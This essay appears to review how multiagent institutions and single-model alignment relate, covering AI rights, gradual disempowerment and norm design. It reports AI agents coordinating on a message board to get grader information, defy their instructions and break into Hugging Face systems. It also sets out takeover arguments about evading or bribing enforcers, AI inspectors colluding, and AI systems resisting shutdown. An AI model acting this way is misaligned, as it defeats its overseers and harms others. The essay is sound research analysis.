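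No agent alerted a human. Only three to six considered it, but they decided it was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Instead, some agents reported their concerns to the board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. This made the board a rival to OpenAI's own institution, since agents took orders from it and brought complaints to it.

### What the incident means for the two views

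The incident supports the normative multiagent view's claim that testing agents one at a time is not enough. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached. Törnberg also cites the incident as an example of informal practices that can develop alongside the formal rules and lead to aims that nobody assigned.

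It is also a warning for that view, because the board was in some ways a successful institution. Its members divided their work, settled some disputes peacefully and made sacrifices for each other. Its norms might score well on cooperation among the agents, but the people at Hugging Face would have given them a very low score.

Supporters of the single-optimizer view can point out that most of the agents were copies of one model, that over 90% of those on the board joined in, and that their ethical objections rarely changed what they did. This suggests a shared flaw, which a fine on one agent would not have corrected. But the incident did not involve one powerful system with a plan of its own. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wanted information about the grader. Few agents reasoned about hiding from people, and the investigators did not examine whether the agents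 would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

The cause is also unclear. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed orders from the board, but the investigators did not examine this. They also studied the agents that had found the board, a small share of those that OpenAI launched, so we can't tell from their figures how often ordinary agents would behave like this. The rules that the agents broke were mainly isolation and instructions, so we can't use the case to judge whether fines or suspensions would have worked.

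One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot", while stressing that this was a personal opinion. The description is fair, because agents of roughly equal ability organised themselves and broke into another company's systems. The attack doesn't show what a single agent with far greater ability would do.

### The argument from superior capability

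Supporters of the single-optimizer view argue that no institution could hold such an agent. The argument has four premises:

1. An institution can restrain an agent without scruples only by making an action impossible or by making it cost more than it brings.
2. Both methods depend on enforcers and equipment that the agent may be able to affect.
3. An agent far more capable than all of the enforcers together can evade, deceive, bribe or overpower them at a cost it can afford.
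4. The agent has goals that it would serve by breaking the rules.

It follows that the agent will break the rules, so people have to get its goals right before it becomes that capable.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An institution might also teach an agent to care about its rules, but the agent would then have scruples. The second premise holds for nearly every real institution, but it depends on what the agent can reach. A superintelligent program on a sealed computer has few ways to affect an inspector unless someone talks to it or acts on its answers.

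Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. An agent that plans better than people doesn't necessarily have money, machines or allies. Defining "far more capable" to include everything needed to defeat the enforcers avoids this objection, but it makes the premise true by definition. The question then becomes whether anyone will build such an agent. So far, no developer has kept a long lead, though faster progress could turn a short lead into a large one.

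Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system with even moderate power to get things done in the world could pose a catastrophic risk if its goals conflict with people's and it can reason strategically.

The fourth premise may hold even for an agent that only wants to finish its task and has no desire to rule, as the agents with impossible tasks showed. But how far an agent would go depends on what else it values, so the argument is strongest for an agent far ahead of everyone and indifferent to the harm it causes. For an agent only somewhat ahead, whether the rules hold depends on how much its abilities lower the expected penalty and on the cost of influence.

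### Can other AI systems enforce the rules?

One reply is that people needn't match the agent's abilities, because other AI systems can. If several systems are about equally capable, the others together can outmatch any one of them. A market could pay AI inspectors for catching false labels.

Suppose two inspectors discover a false label worth 10 euros to the seller. The market pays 6 euros for a report and splits the reward if both report. The seller offers each inspector 4 euros if neither reports.

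| | Inspector 2 keeps quiet | Inspector 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector 1 keeps quiet** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Inspector 1 reports** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

The inspectors face a prisoner's dilemma that works in people's favour. An inspector who cares only about money does better by reporting, whatever the other inspector does. To keep both quiet, the seller would have to offer each of them more than 6 euros, which would cost more than the label earns. Two corruptible inspectors can therefore enforce a rule as long as they decide separately.

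If the two inspectors decide together, they both keep quiet and get 4 euros each instead of 3. Two copies of the same model might do this without any contact. The market can prevent this by paying more than 10 euros for a report, because each inspector then gets more than 5 even when they split the reward, and the seller can't afford to match that.

Paying inspectors won't work if they share an aim that matters more to them than the reward. In July, agents helped strangers cheat without being paid, often to their own disadvantage. Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their investigation. They had so many records that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

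Enforcement by other AI systems is therefore a good way to deal with one rogue agent among many rivals with different designs and interests, but it works poorly if the enforcers share the offender's flaw or if all of them would gain from ignoring the people they work for.

### Can a stake in the rules keep agents loyal to them?

Salib and Goldstein propose to give AI systems a reason to want the rules to last. They consider AI systems that are at least as intelligent as people and can carry out long-term plans. Under current law, a company owns such a system. If the system's goals match the company's by only 40%, the company will want to shut it down or replace it with one whose goals match by 80%. The system will expect this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does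 best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

They argue that threatening the system with further penalties won't help much, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise not to shut it down isn't credible, since people could break it later. A peace contract can't solve the problem either, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue.

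They propose instead to give these AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. For example, people could then give an AI system computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a type of cancer. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and benefits both sides. Over many years, the gains from trade could far exceed what either side could win by fighting.

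Suppose an AI system earns 5 a year from trade, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. Peace is then worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50. If a successful attack would bring it 100 and a failed one nothing, it keeps the peace as long as its chance of success is below 50%. Letting an AI system own property also makes ordinary penalties more effective, because it has something to lose.

But the chance of success rises with capability. At 80%, the attack is worth 80 and the system attacks, unless trade is worth more by then. The value of trade will depend on what people can still offer.

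Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could give people something to offer for longer than many expect. Suppose an AI system can grade 100 boxes of hake or write 10 market reports in an hour, while a person can grade 20 boxes or write one report. The AI system is better at both tasks, but each side gains if the person grades 20 boxes in exchange for one and a half reports. The person gets half a report more than she could have written in that hour. The AI system saves 12 minutes, enough to write two reports, so it also gains half a report.

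If the AI system becomes 100 times faster at both tasks, the same trade still benefits both sides. But the half a report it gains would now take it less than two seconds to produce, down from three minutes. If the electricity the person uses could power more than two seconds of its work, it would gain more by taking the electricity. Comparative advantage shows that trade can remain worthwhile, but not that it will be worth more than seizing what people own.

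The rights also carry risks. An AI system that can own property can use it to pay for lobbying, hire people and buy companies, which are all lawful ways to gain influence over the rules. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal would solve every problem, and they also consider imposing legal duties on AI systems. The proposal depends on AI systems believing that human courts will treat them fairly. If Basu is right about people, that trust could take a long time to build.

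Giving AI systems a stake is most promising for those that need people and aren't sure they would win a conflict. A system that is certain to win and needs nothing from anyone would keep a bargain only because of its own values.

### Can people keep the power to amend the rules?

The last reply is that people can let agents run an institution as long as people can still change its rules or shut it down. Törnberg's principles include this kind of human authority. It doesn't require anyone to foresee every loophole, because people can close one after an agent finds it.

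To use this power, people need to find out that something is wrong, decide what to do about it and have their decision carried out. An agent can interfere at each point. Suppose the market's owner reviews the rules once a year and asks her agent to summarise the complaints. If the agent omits those about itself, she will approve rules that she would have changed, even though she still has the authority to change them. If the same agent also runs the market's software, it can delay or ignore a new rule that conflicts with its goals. The information and the software should therefore come from sources that the agent doesn't control.

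People can also lose influence gradually without any agent trying to take it from them.

In July, OpenAI was able to intervene, but slowly. Agents had been using an earlier message board, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI paused some of its tests and, on 6 July, moved to a new system, which wiped the board. It let the tests restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new board, because they still had the same impossible tasks and could still find a way to leave messages.

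On 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the intrusion. The investigators think something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest, and some of them waited for their access to return. These agents could still be stopped, even though they had ignored their instructions for days.

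A far more capable agent might prepare for such an intervention in advance, so people would have to act before it was ready. Hundreds of agents had joined the intrusion less than three days after the first message on the new board. A committee that met monthly to revise the rules would probably have acted too late.

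## Can institutions drift away from people without any agent seizing power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures even if every AI system did what its principal asked. In July, an outage and a break-in showed people that something was wrong, but a slower loss of control might not give any such warning.

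They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. They consider modern economies and governments fairly well aligned in this sense, but they worry that AI may remove one of the things that keep them aligned.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to their complaints. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than voting. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without it.

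| | What it needs from people | How this protects them | How AI could remove the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Work and spending | Firms have to pay wages and make things people want. | AI systems do the work, and automated firms trade mostly with one another. |
| **State** | Taxes, officials, soldiers and consent | People can withhold taxes, refuse orders or revolt. | AI firms pay most of the taxes, and machines do the policing. |
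| **Culture** | People who create and spread ideas | An idea that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. | AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates. |

Needing people has never fully stopped institutions from harming them, and some have committed genocide. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions that depended on people eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An institution that runs on machines might survive that failure.

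Institutions can drift away from people without anyone planning it. The fish buyer let her agent bid without asking her because slower bidders got no fish, and companies and armies face similar pressure to delegate decisions. AI systems may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a company that profits from weak pollution rules will get even weaker ones if AI makes its lobbying more effective.

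Trouble in one institution can then spread to others. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less influence over decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

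### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country has 20 million inhabitants and taxes wages at 30% and profits at 25%. AI then triples the country's economy but halves total wages. The amounts in the table are in billions of euros a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax on profits | 100 | 675 |
| Total revenue | 280 | 765 |
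| Share of revenue from wages | 64% | 12% |

The state keeps spending 280 billion on services and pays out the other 485 billion as a basic income of 24,250 euros per person. After-tax wages fall from 21,000 to 10,500 euros per inhabitant, but total income rises to 34,750. People are about two-thirds richer, even if they own no shares.

They are also in a weaker position. The state used to get most of its revenue from their wages, and now they get 70% of their income from the state. Cutting wages by a tenth would once have cost the treasury 18 billion euros, while cutting profits by a tenth would have cost it 10 billion. Now the wage cut would cost 9 billion and the profit cut 67.5 billion. A minister who cares only about revenue therefore has much more reason to protect the AI firms than to protect jobs.

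Suppose also that all the AI systems in this country are obedient. The finance minister asks one of them how to increase revenue, and it correctly replies that data centres need cheaper electricity. She approves this, and households pay more. A year later, it correctly reports that training colleges cost more than they bring in, and she closes half of them. The police chief asks for faster responses and fewer shootings, and machines deliver both. Then a government orders the police to break up a peaceful protest, and the machines obey an order that human officers might have refused. No system has lied, exceeded its authority or sought power.

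Elections continue throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to mean less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The people in this country could still regain theirs by electing a government that reverses these decisions. They would lose that option if a government cancelled the election and no official or soldier was in a position to refuse. The drift therefore matters even while elections continue, because it removes much of what used to stop governments from cancelling them.

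### Why neither view raises an alarm

A safety researcher with the single-optimizer view would check the systems in the finance ministry, the police and the AI firms for hidden goals. She would find none, because each system does what its principal asked and would not resist being switched off.

A researcher with the normative multiagent view would check the country's norms against the values their designers wrote down. Suppose the designers set goals the way Noriega and colleagues recommend for online institutions: every inhabitant should have at least 20,000 euros a year, the state should pay benefits on time, and crime should not rise. The country meets all three, and its prosperity score has gone up. But nobody wrote down that people should be able to change how the country is run, so the check would not cover it. The equality score in Montes and Sierra's tax society had a similar gap,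 since it ignored the tax evaders who had become rich.

The designers could add the missing value, but they would need a way to measure it. "Every adult may vote" is easy to check, but it was equally true before and after the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest using the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These numbers would show that people's role is shrinking, but not when people could no longer reverse the change, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question.

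### Whose values do the norms encode?

People also disagree about what their institutions should do. As LaCroix points out, a system can perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others. He counts both the people a system affects and the companies that build it among its principals.

Whoever sets up the formal models makes this choice and often decides what each value means. The mathematics works equally well whether that designer represents everyone or a ruling family.

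Suppose the government considers cutting the basic income by a tenth to pay for cheaper electricity for AI firms. The firms' owners, who make up 1% of the population, give the change a score of 0.5, and everyone else gives it −0.2.

| Whose preferences count | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Everyone equally | −0.19 |
| Each group in proportion to the tax it pays (88% and 12%) | 0.42 |
| Only the owners | 0.50 |

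The same policy is misaligned by the first method and well aligned by the other two. Likewise, in Riad and colleagues' simulations, the norms that gave the richest fifth nearly all the wealth matched that group's own values very well. An institution can therefore drift towards a small group while its degree of alignment rises, provided that the same group decides whose preferences count.

### When values and norms both change

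These calculations treat people's values as fixed, but *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) lets them change. It considers systems in which each person or organisation has an artificial agent that represents its values. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its members' values and its norms agree, so that members can follow the norms without acting against what they care about.

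An equilibrium can fail because members want different things, because they discover what they value only when they have to act on it, or because the norms ignore some members. It can also end when members join or leave. Ajmeri and colleagues describe restoring it through norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules, or value reflection, in which members reconsider their priorities.

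They expect both processes to have tipping points. If enough members lose confidence that an organisation will protect something they value, such as security, they stop following its norms and force a revision. In the other direction, a successful norm can permanently change what its members value. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, and members cannot coordinate around norms that change too fast.

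This approach could detect some kinds of drift. Ajmeri and colleagues want organisations to measure misalignment continuously, using signs such as broken rules, disputes and falling trust. They also want to distinguish members who comply because they agree from those who comply because they are afraid. In the country with the basic income, growing distrust might show up long before anyone cancelled an election.

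But a system can also reach equilibrium by losing the people who disagree. Suppose a fish market reserves a tenth of its hake for local shops. Of its 100 members, 60 are local crews who support the rule and 40 are exporters who oppose it. Then 30 crews retire and exporters take their places. Only 30 members now support the rule, so the market drops it. The new rules suit 70 members, up from 60, so by this count the market is closer to equilibrium than it was at the start. The local shops, which never had a vote, lose their reserved hake.

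Equilibrium would also return if the members who wanted a say stopped wanting one. Kulveit and colleagues stress that culture shapes what people want, so AI systems that produced most of a country's news and entertainment could greatly affect its values, even if the systems' owners did not intend this.

Ajmeri and colleagues propose measures that offer some protection against these outcomes. The measures would take account of minority values and let members contest a norm by breaking it in small, low-risk ways and explaining why. They think some disobedience can be good for a system. But these safeguards mostly help current members, and they note that a revised norm may instead follow the values of an organisation's "owners". Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it doesn't show whether the measures would give a warning in time.

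### Slow decline and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. With an accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

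| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited harm |
| **Spread** | Quickly, to almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, where the harms interact |
| **Course** | Each gain in power makes the next one easier | Society gradually loses its ability to recover |

Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked news has destroyed public trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash. People no longer believe official announcements, and they riot. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

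Small harms that build up over years can make a later shock much more dangerous. Suppose a blackout leads to collapse only if five independent safeguards all fail, such as emergency power, the banks and public trust. If each fails 10% of the time, the chance of collapse is 1 in 100,000. If years of smaller harms have raised each failure rate to 50%, the chance is about 1 in 32, roughly 3,000 times as high.

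Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe slow processes involving many systems, but people would experience them very differently. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, there is a lot of visible harm before the collapse. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit's group describes, the economy may boom, crime may fall and public services may improve. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that watch for growing fragility in each sector, as financial regulators do for banks. Such bodies could easily miss a state that was becoming more stable because it needed its people less.

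### Would people let it happen?

People who lose their jobs and their say are likely to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for leaving this out, arguing that they include only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Fear of advanced AI could also cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

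The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because firms and countries that hold back would lose to those that don't, and because automated police could stop unrest before it grew. Still, these political predictions have little evidence behind them, and Jedlička is right that conflict could send events in many directions.

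Timing may be a bigger problem for the resisters. People have the most leverage before AI replaces them, when a strike can still stop the economy. In the example, losing a tenth of all wages would cost the state 6% of its revenue before replacement, even without counting lost profits, and about 1% afterwards. But most people have little reason to use this leverage while they have it, because they are getting richer.

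*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that work on the problem can wait. A takeover or coup might leave no chance to respond, whereas people will understand a gradual problem much better once it begins. They could also use powerful AI to help solve it, as long as that AI isn't severely misaligned. This is a good argument for giving sudden risks priority.

Early success can hide gradual drift, which weakens the case for ignoring it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might go. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well, so others copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand public services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are drifting from people's interests might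 appear only after that.

Another objection is that some people would stay in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects power to end up with a few people, or with AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense, rather than slipping away from everyone. In the example, the few would be the owners of the AI firms and perhaps some ministers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even politicians may lose touch with the decisions made in their name. But a minister who follows her system's advice because she wants the revenue still has power and chooses how to use it. The claim that everyone would lose control, including those at the top, is the least convincing part of the argument, but the claim that most people would lose influence doesn't depend on it.

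Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include giving people loyal AI delegates to represent them, but they don't think that aligning individual systems is enough. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant was unsure whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get a delegate or doubt that delegates would solve the problem. Both doubts are reasonable. A delegate could make voting much more effective by warning a citizen about a bad law and helping her organise with others, but it couldn't restore the bargaining power she had when the economy needed her work.

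People could lose control of AI without losing what they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of what matters to it without directly controlling AI systems. In the same way, airline passengers can choose where they go without knowing how to fly the plane. 80,000 Hours also accepts that some futures in which benevolent AI systems run society could be very good. The danger is that people could hand over control by accident, in a way few would endorse, and then be unable to take it back.

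### The evidence so far

Nobody has observed a society that needs no human labour, so the evidence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of the US economy has stayed at about 60% for over a century. By that measure, the replacement of human labour that their argument depends on had not begun.

Some studies suggest how this drift could begin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models and connects it to the wider argument about institutions. It suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in teams of AI agents,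 though it mostly disappeared with a newer model.

A small example from culture is Sydney, the moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of later models' training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other developers now take on the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

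The closest precedent for the tax state example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on Arab states where governments that taxed little faced less pressure from citizens and bought the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Pensioners are another, because they do little paid work but have great political influence in many countries through voting. These two cases suggest that strong democratic institutions can survive a weaker economic bond between the state and its people. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its workers, and pensioners live among younger people whose work the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves. So neither case shows what would happen to a democracy that needed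 nobody's work.

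## How can the two views be combined?

A country can gradually stop serving its people even while its AI systems obey orders and its institutions meet every written goal. Anyone who checks the systems and the rules separately will miss this, and several groups of researchers now want to work on both together. Pierucci and colleagues, who proposed the governance graph, argue that alignment research has to design institutions as well as train models. Both are needed because neither an objective nor a rulebook can cover every case.

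### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party must do in every situation. Real contracts are never complete, because nobody can foresee every situation and writing down even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield pointed out that a machine's objective is incomplete for much the same reasons.

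Human contracts have gaps, but they still work because people can rely on laws and norms outside the contract. A restaurant owner who hires someone to buy fish doesn't need a clause against taking boxes from another buyer's van, because both of them know the law and can guess what the other buyers would think. If they later disagree about a case that neither foresaw, a court can decide what the contract implied.

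An agent that has only its objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, so it also needs to be able to read norms by working out what the people around it would accept.

Giving the agent a long list of norms wouldn't be enough, because norms have gaps too. Rules have to be general to cover many cases, so communities have courts, referees and juries to decide how a rule applies to an unusual case. A person who faces such a case before any of them has ruled on it has to predict the ruling, and so does an agent.

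### A misprinted price

Suppose a crew wants to sell two boxes of hake on the market's website for 40 euros each but types 4 by mistake. A restaurant's agent has the objective "buy two boxes of hake at the lowest price." The market's rules make every sale final, and neither the rules nor the agent's instructions cover misprints, so an agent that follows both literally will pay 8 euros for fish worth 80.

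Most people would see something wrong with this. In many legal systems, a buyer who knew that a price was a mistake can't hold the seller to it, but a buyer who reasonably thought it was a bargain often can. Crews sometimes sell leftover hake for almost nothing at the end of the day, so an agent that refused every low price would fail its owner.

### Reading the norms

Hadfield proposes combining the two views through normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. Sanctions here include fines, complaints, criticism and refusals to trade. A competent agent predicts how the community would judge an action and how likely anyone is to punish it.

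As with fines, the agent's choice depends on the chance of punishment. Suppose the restaurant's agent thinks that a jury of market members would rule against it 80% of the time, and that a ruling would cancel the sale and cost its owner 100 euros in lost business. If the crew is certain to complain, the agent does better to point out the mistake. If only one crew in ten would notice and complain, buying the boxes gains about 58 euros on average. So an agent that is only competent will exploit crews that don't check their records. Hadfield's account therefore adds normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's standards even when nobody will punish a violation. This is measured by sanction regret, the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those it would take if it followed the community's norms, with later ones counting for less. An agent that quietly takes advantage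 of three misprints has a regret of nearly 3, even if no crew complains.

The institution has to provide its standards in a form that agents can use at their own speed. One proposal is for model specification institutions, whose members the community would choose democratically. The members would write a document of standards, produce example rulings for training, and answer agents' questions as they arise. The restaurant's agent could ask whether it may buy hake at a tenth of the usual price and receive a prediction of what a human jury would decide. If agents could learn a rule only by breaking it, a thousand copies that don't share what they learn might each break it at least once.

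Agents would also have to help with enforcement, for example by refusing to trade with buyers who exploit misprints. People behave well partly because others will shun them if they don't. If they come to trade mostly with agents that never shun anyone, they lose that reason to behave well.

### Agents that judge the rules

A competent agent predicts what the community will accept. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) want "value-aware" agents that can also judge whether the community's norms are good. A person gives each agent its values as goals with minimum scores, much as Noriega and colleagues proposed for online institutions, and sets higher minimums for more important values.

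The restaurant owner might measure fairness as the price paid divided by the usual price, with a minimum of 0.8. Buying the misprinted box scores 0.1, so the agent looks for a better option, such as asking the crew whether the price is right.

It can also evaluate the rule that every sale is final, by formal reasoning or by simulating the market with and without it. If the simulated crews often lose boxes to misprints, the agent can propose that sellers get ten minutes to correct a price. Agents with other owners may object that sellers would use this to back out of honest sales. The agents then have to reach agreement by voting, bargaining or arguing.

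In Montes and Sierra's tax society, a program outside the society chose the norms. Here, the agents choose the norms themselves, and people choose the agents' values. The institution needs only a fair procedure for agreeing on norms, but the agents need sound values and the ability to foresee a norm's effects.

Montes and colleagues think people would keep complete control over what the values mean. That is plausible when a programmer writes the goals, but much less so for a language model, because training may leave it with goals that nobody intended. They would also let agents decide when to break a norm. This would be welcome if an agent gave back a misprinted box even though the sale was final, but less so if it ignored its owner's credit limit because it thought the limit was unfair. Their paper is conceptual, so it has no experiments to show which kind of norm-breaking would be more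 common.

### Why the owner wants cheap fish

The owner's instruction to find the lowest price is itself a poor summary of what she wants. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that what people value gets lost in this way at every level of society. A person wants meaningful connection, a social media platform reduces this to engagement, its managers count daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The paper's goal, full-stack alignment, is to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

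In the fish market, the owner wants good meals, a manageable budget and crews that are glad to sell to her. Her agent's only instruction is "lowest price". The market exists to serve buyers and crews, but it earns a commission on every completed sale, which gives it an incentive to keep misprinted sales final.

Edelman and colleagues think part of the problem is how researchers represent values. A list of preferences can record that the owner would rather pay 4 euros than 40, but not why. A written principle such as "be fair" doesn't settle what counts as fair or when fairness matters more than a bargain. They propose thick models of value, which would record the reasons behind a value and how it relates to other values, and separate lasting values from impulses and slogans.

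One existing method uses a language model to interview people about their values. In one study, the model asked Americans about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began by citing the Bible. When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, they mentioned, for example, whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. The study did not test whether a model that follows the graph behaves better.

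A thick model of the owner's values would include her concern for the crews' trust, so her agent would point out the misprint. To change the market itself, Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that bargain for thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much the customers benefit. Such a market would earn less from sales that leave people feeling cheated. This proposal requires more change than any of the others, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical.

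### Layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues, who expect general ability to emerge from networks of agents, rely less on any agent's understanding. They propose four layers of protection:

- **Market design** covers the rules of trade, such as deposits and automatic pauses.
- **Baseline agent safety** covers what an agent needs before it can enter, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable off switch.
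- **Monitoring and oversight** covers the people and programs that watch the market and investigate incidents.
- **Regulation** covers the law outside the market, including liability and insurance.

In the hake example, a price a tenth of the usual one could trigger an automatic pause. A program would hold the payment until an independent AI judge had approved the sale. If the judge found that the buyer had acted in bad faith, the buyer would lose a deposit. Investigators could trace the decision through a log that nobody can alter, and the agent's legal owner would be responsible for any harm.

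The restaurant's agent doesn't need to recognise a misprint for this to work, but somebody must have anticipated unusual prices and set a limit. A price of 4 euros would trigger the pause, but if the crew had typed 34 instead of 40, the sale would probably have gone through.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that careful agents will lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and money. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and taxes on actions that impose costs on others.

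| | What the agent needs | What the institution needs | What happens to the misprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative competence | The ability to predict rulings, and the will to comply when nobody is watching | Bodies that can answer agents' questions quickly | The agent learns that a jury would object and alerts the crew |
| Value-aware agents | Values in the form of goals, and the ability to foresee what a norm will do | A procedure for agreeing on norms | The agent asks the crew and proposes a period for corrections |
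| Full-stack alignment | A detailed model of what its owner values and why | Income that depends on how much people benefit | The agent protects the crew's trust, and the market gains little from keeping the sale final |
| Layered safeguards | Basic reliability and an off switch | Limits, deposits, monitoring and liability | The market pauses the sale and a judge decides |

A market could use several of these at once. For example, a jury of the kind Hadfield's approach requires could give rulings for the AI judge to follow, and value-aware agents could propose better limits for the automatic pause.

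### Testing the model inside its institution

A developer who tested the restaurant's agent alone would learn little about what it does in a market with a jury or a correction period. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution". They propose varying the model, the task, the kind of resource that agents share, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways in which an agent can make amends. Enforcement needs testing because it can itself cause harm, for example when one punishment sets off a cascade of others. Their goal is not simply to maximize cooperation, which is sensible because sellers who fix prices also cooperate.

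Törnberg proposes running such tests on matched populations of AI agents, which have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Human societies with different rules also differ in their members, wealth and history, which makes it hard to tell what any one rule does. One group of a hundred agents could trade under the rule that every sale is final, while an identical group trades with a ten-minute correction period. Researchers could then compare how many misprints the buyers exploited and how many honest sales the sellers cancelled. They should also test rules in combination, because a rule that works alone may fail alongside another.

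Törnberg would score capability and alignment separately, because a rule might help agents sell more fish while making it harder for people to hold them to account. He adds that an experiment can test whether agents stick to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

The rules he wants to test come from seven principles, which he draws from research on human institutions. He applies them to scientific journals, but they also fit a fish market.

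| Principle | Example in the fish market |
|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they all use | Sellers who want their hake inspected help to inspect other sellers' hake |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | An inspector gives reasons for a fine, and the seller can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | Whoever grades the fish doesn't set its price |
| Judgements are varied and independent | Inspectors use models from different developers and record their grades before comparing them |
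| Criticism leads to correction | The market rewards anyone who finds a wrong grade and corrects the record |
| People set the direction, and agents choose the means | People limit the total catch, and agents trade within the limit |
| The institution learns | The market compares rules by experiment and revises them |

Törnberg has no results yet. He designed and runs an online journal for AI researchers that puts several of the principles into practice, so independent tests will be important.

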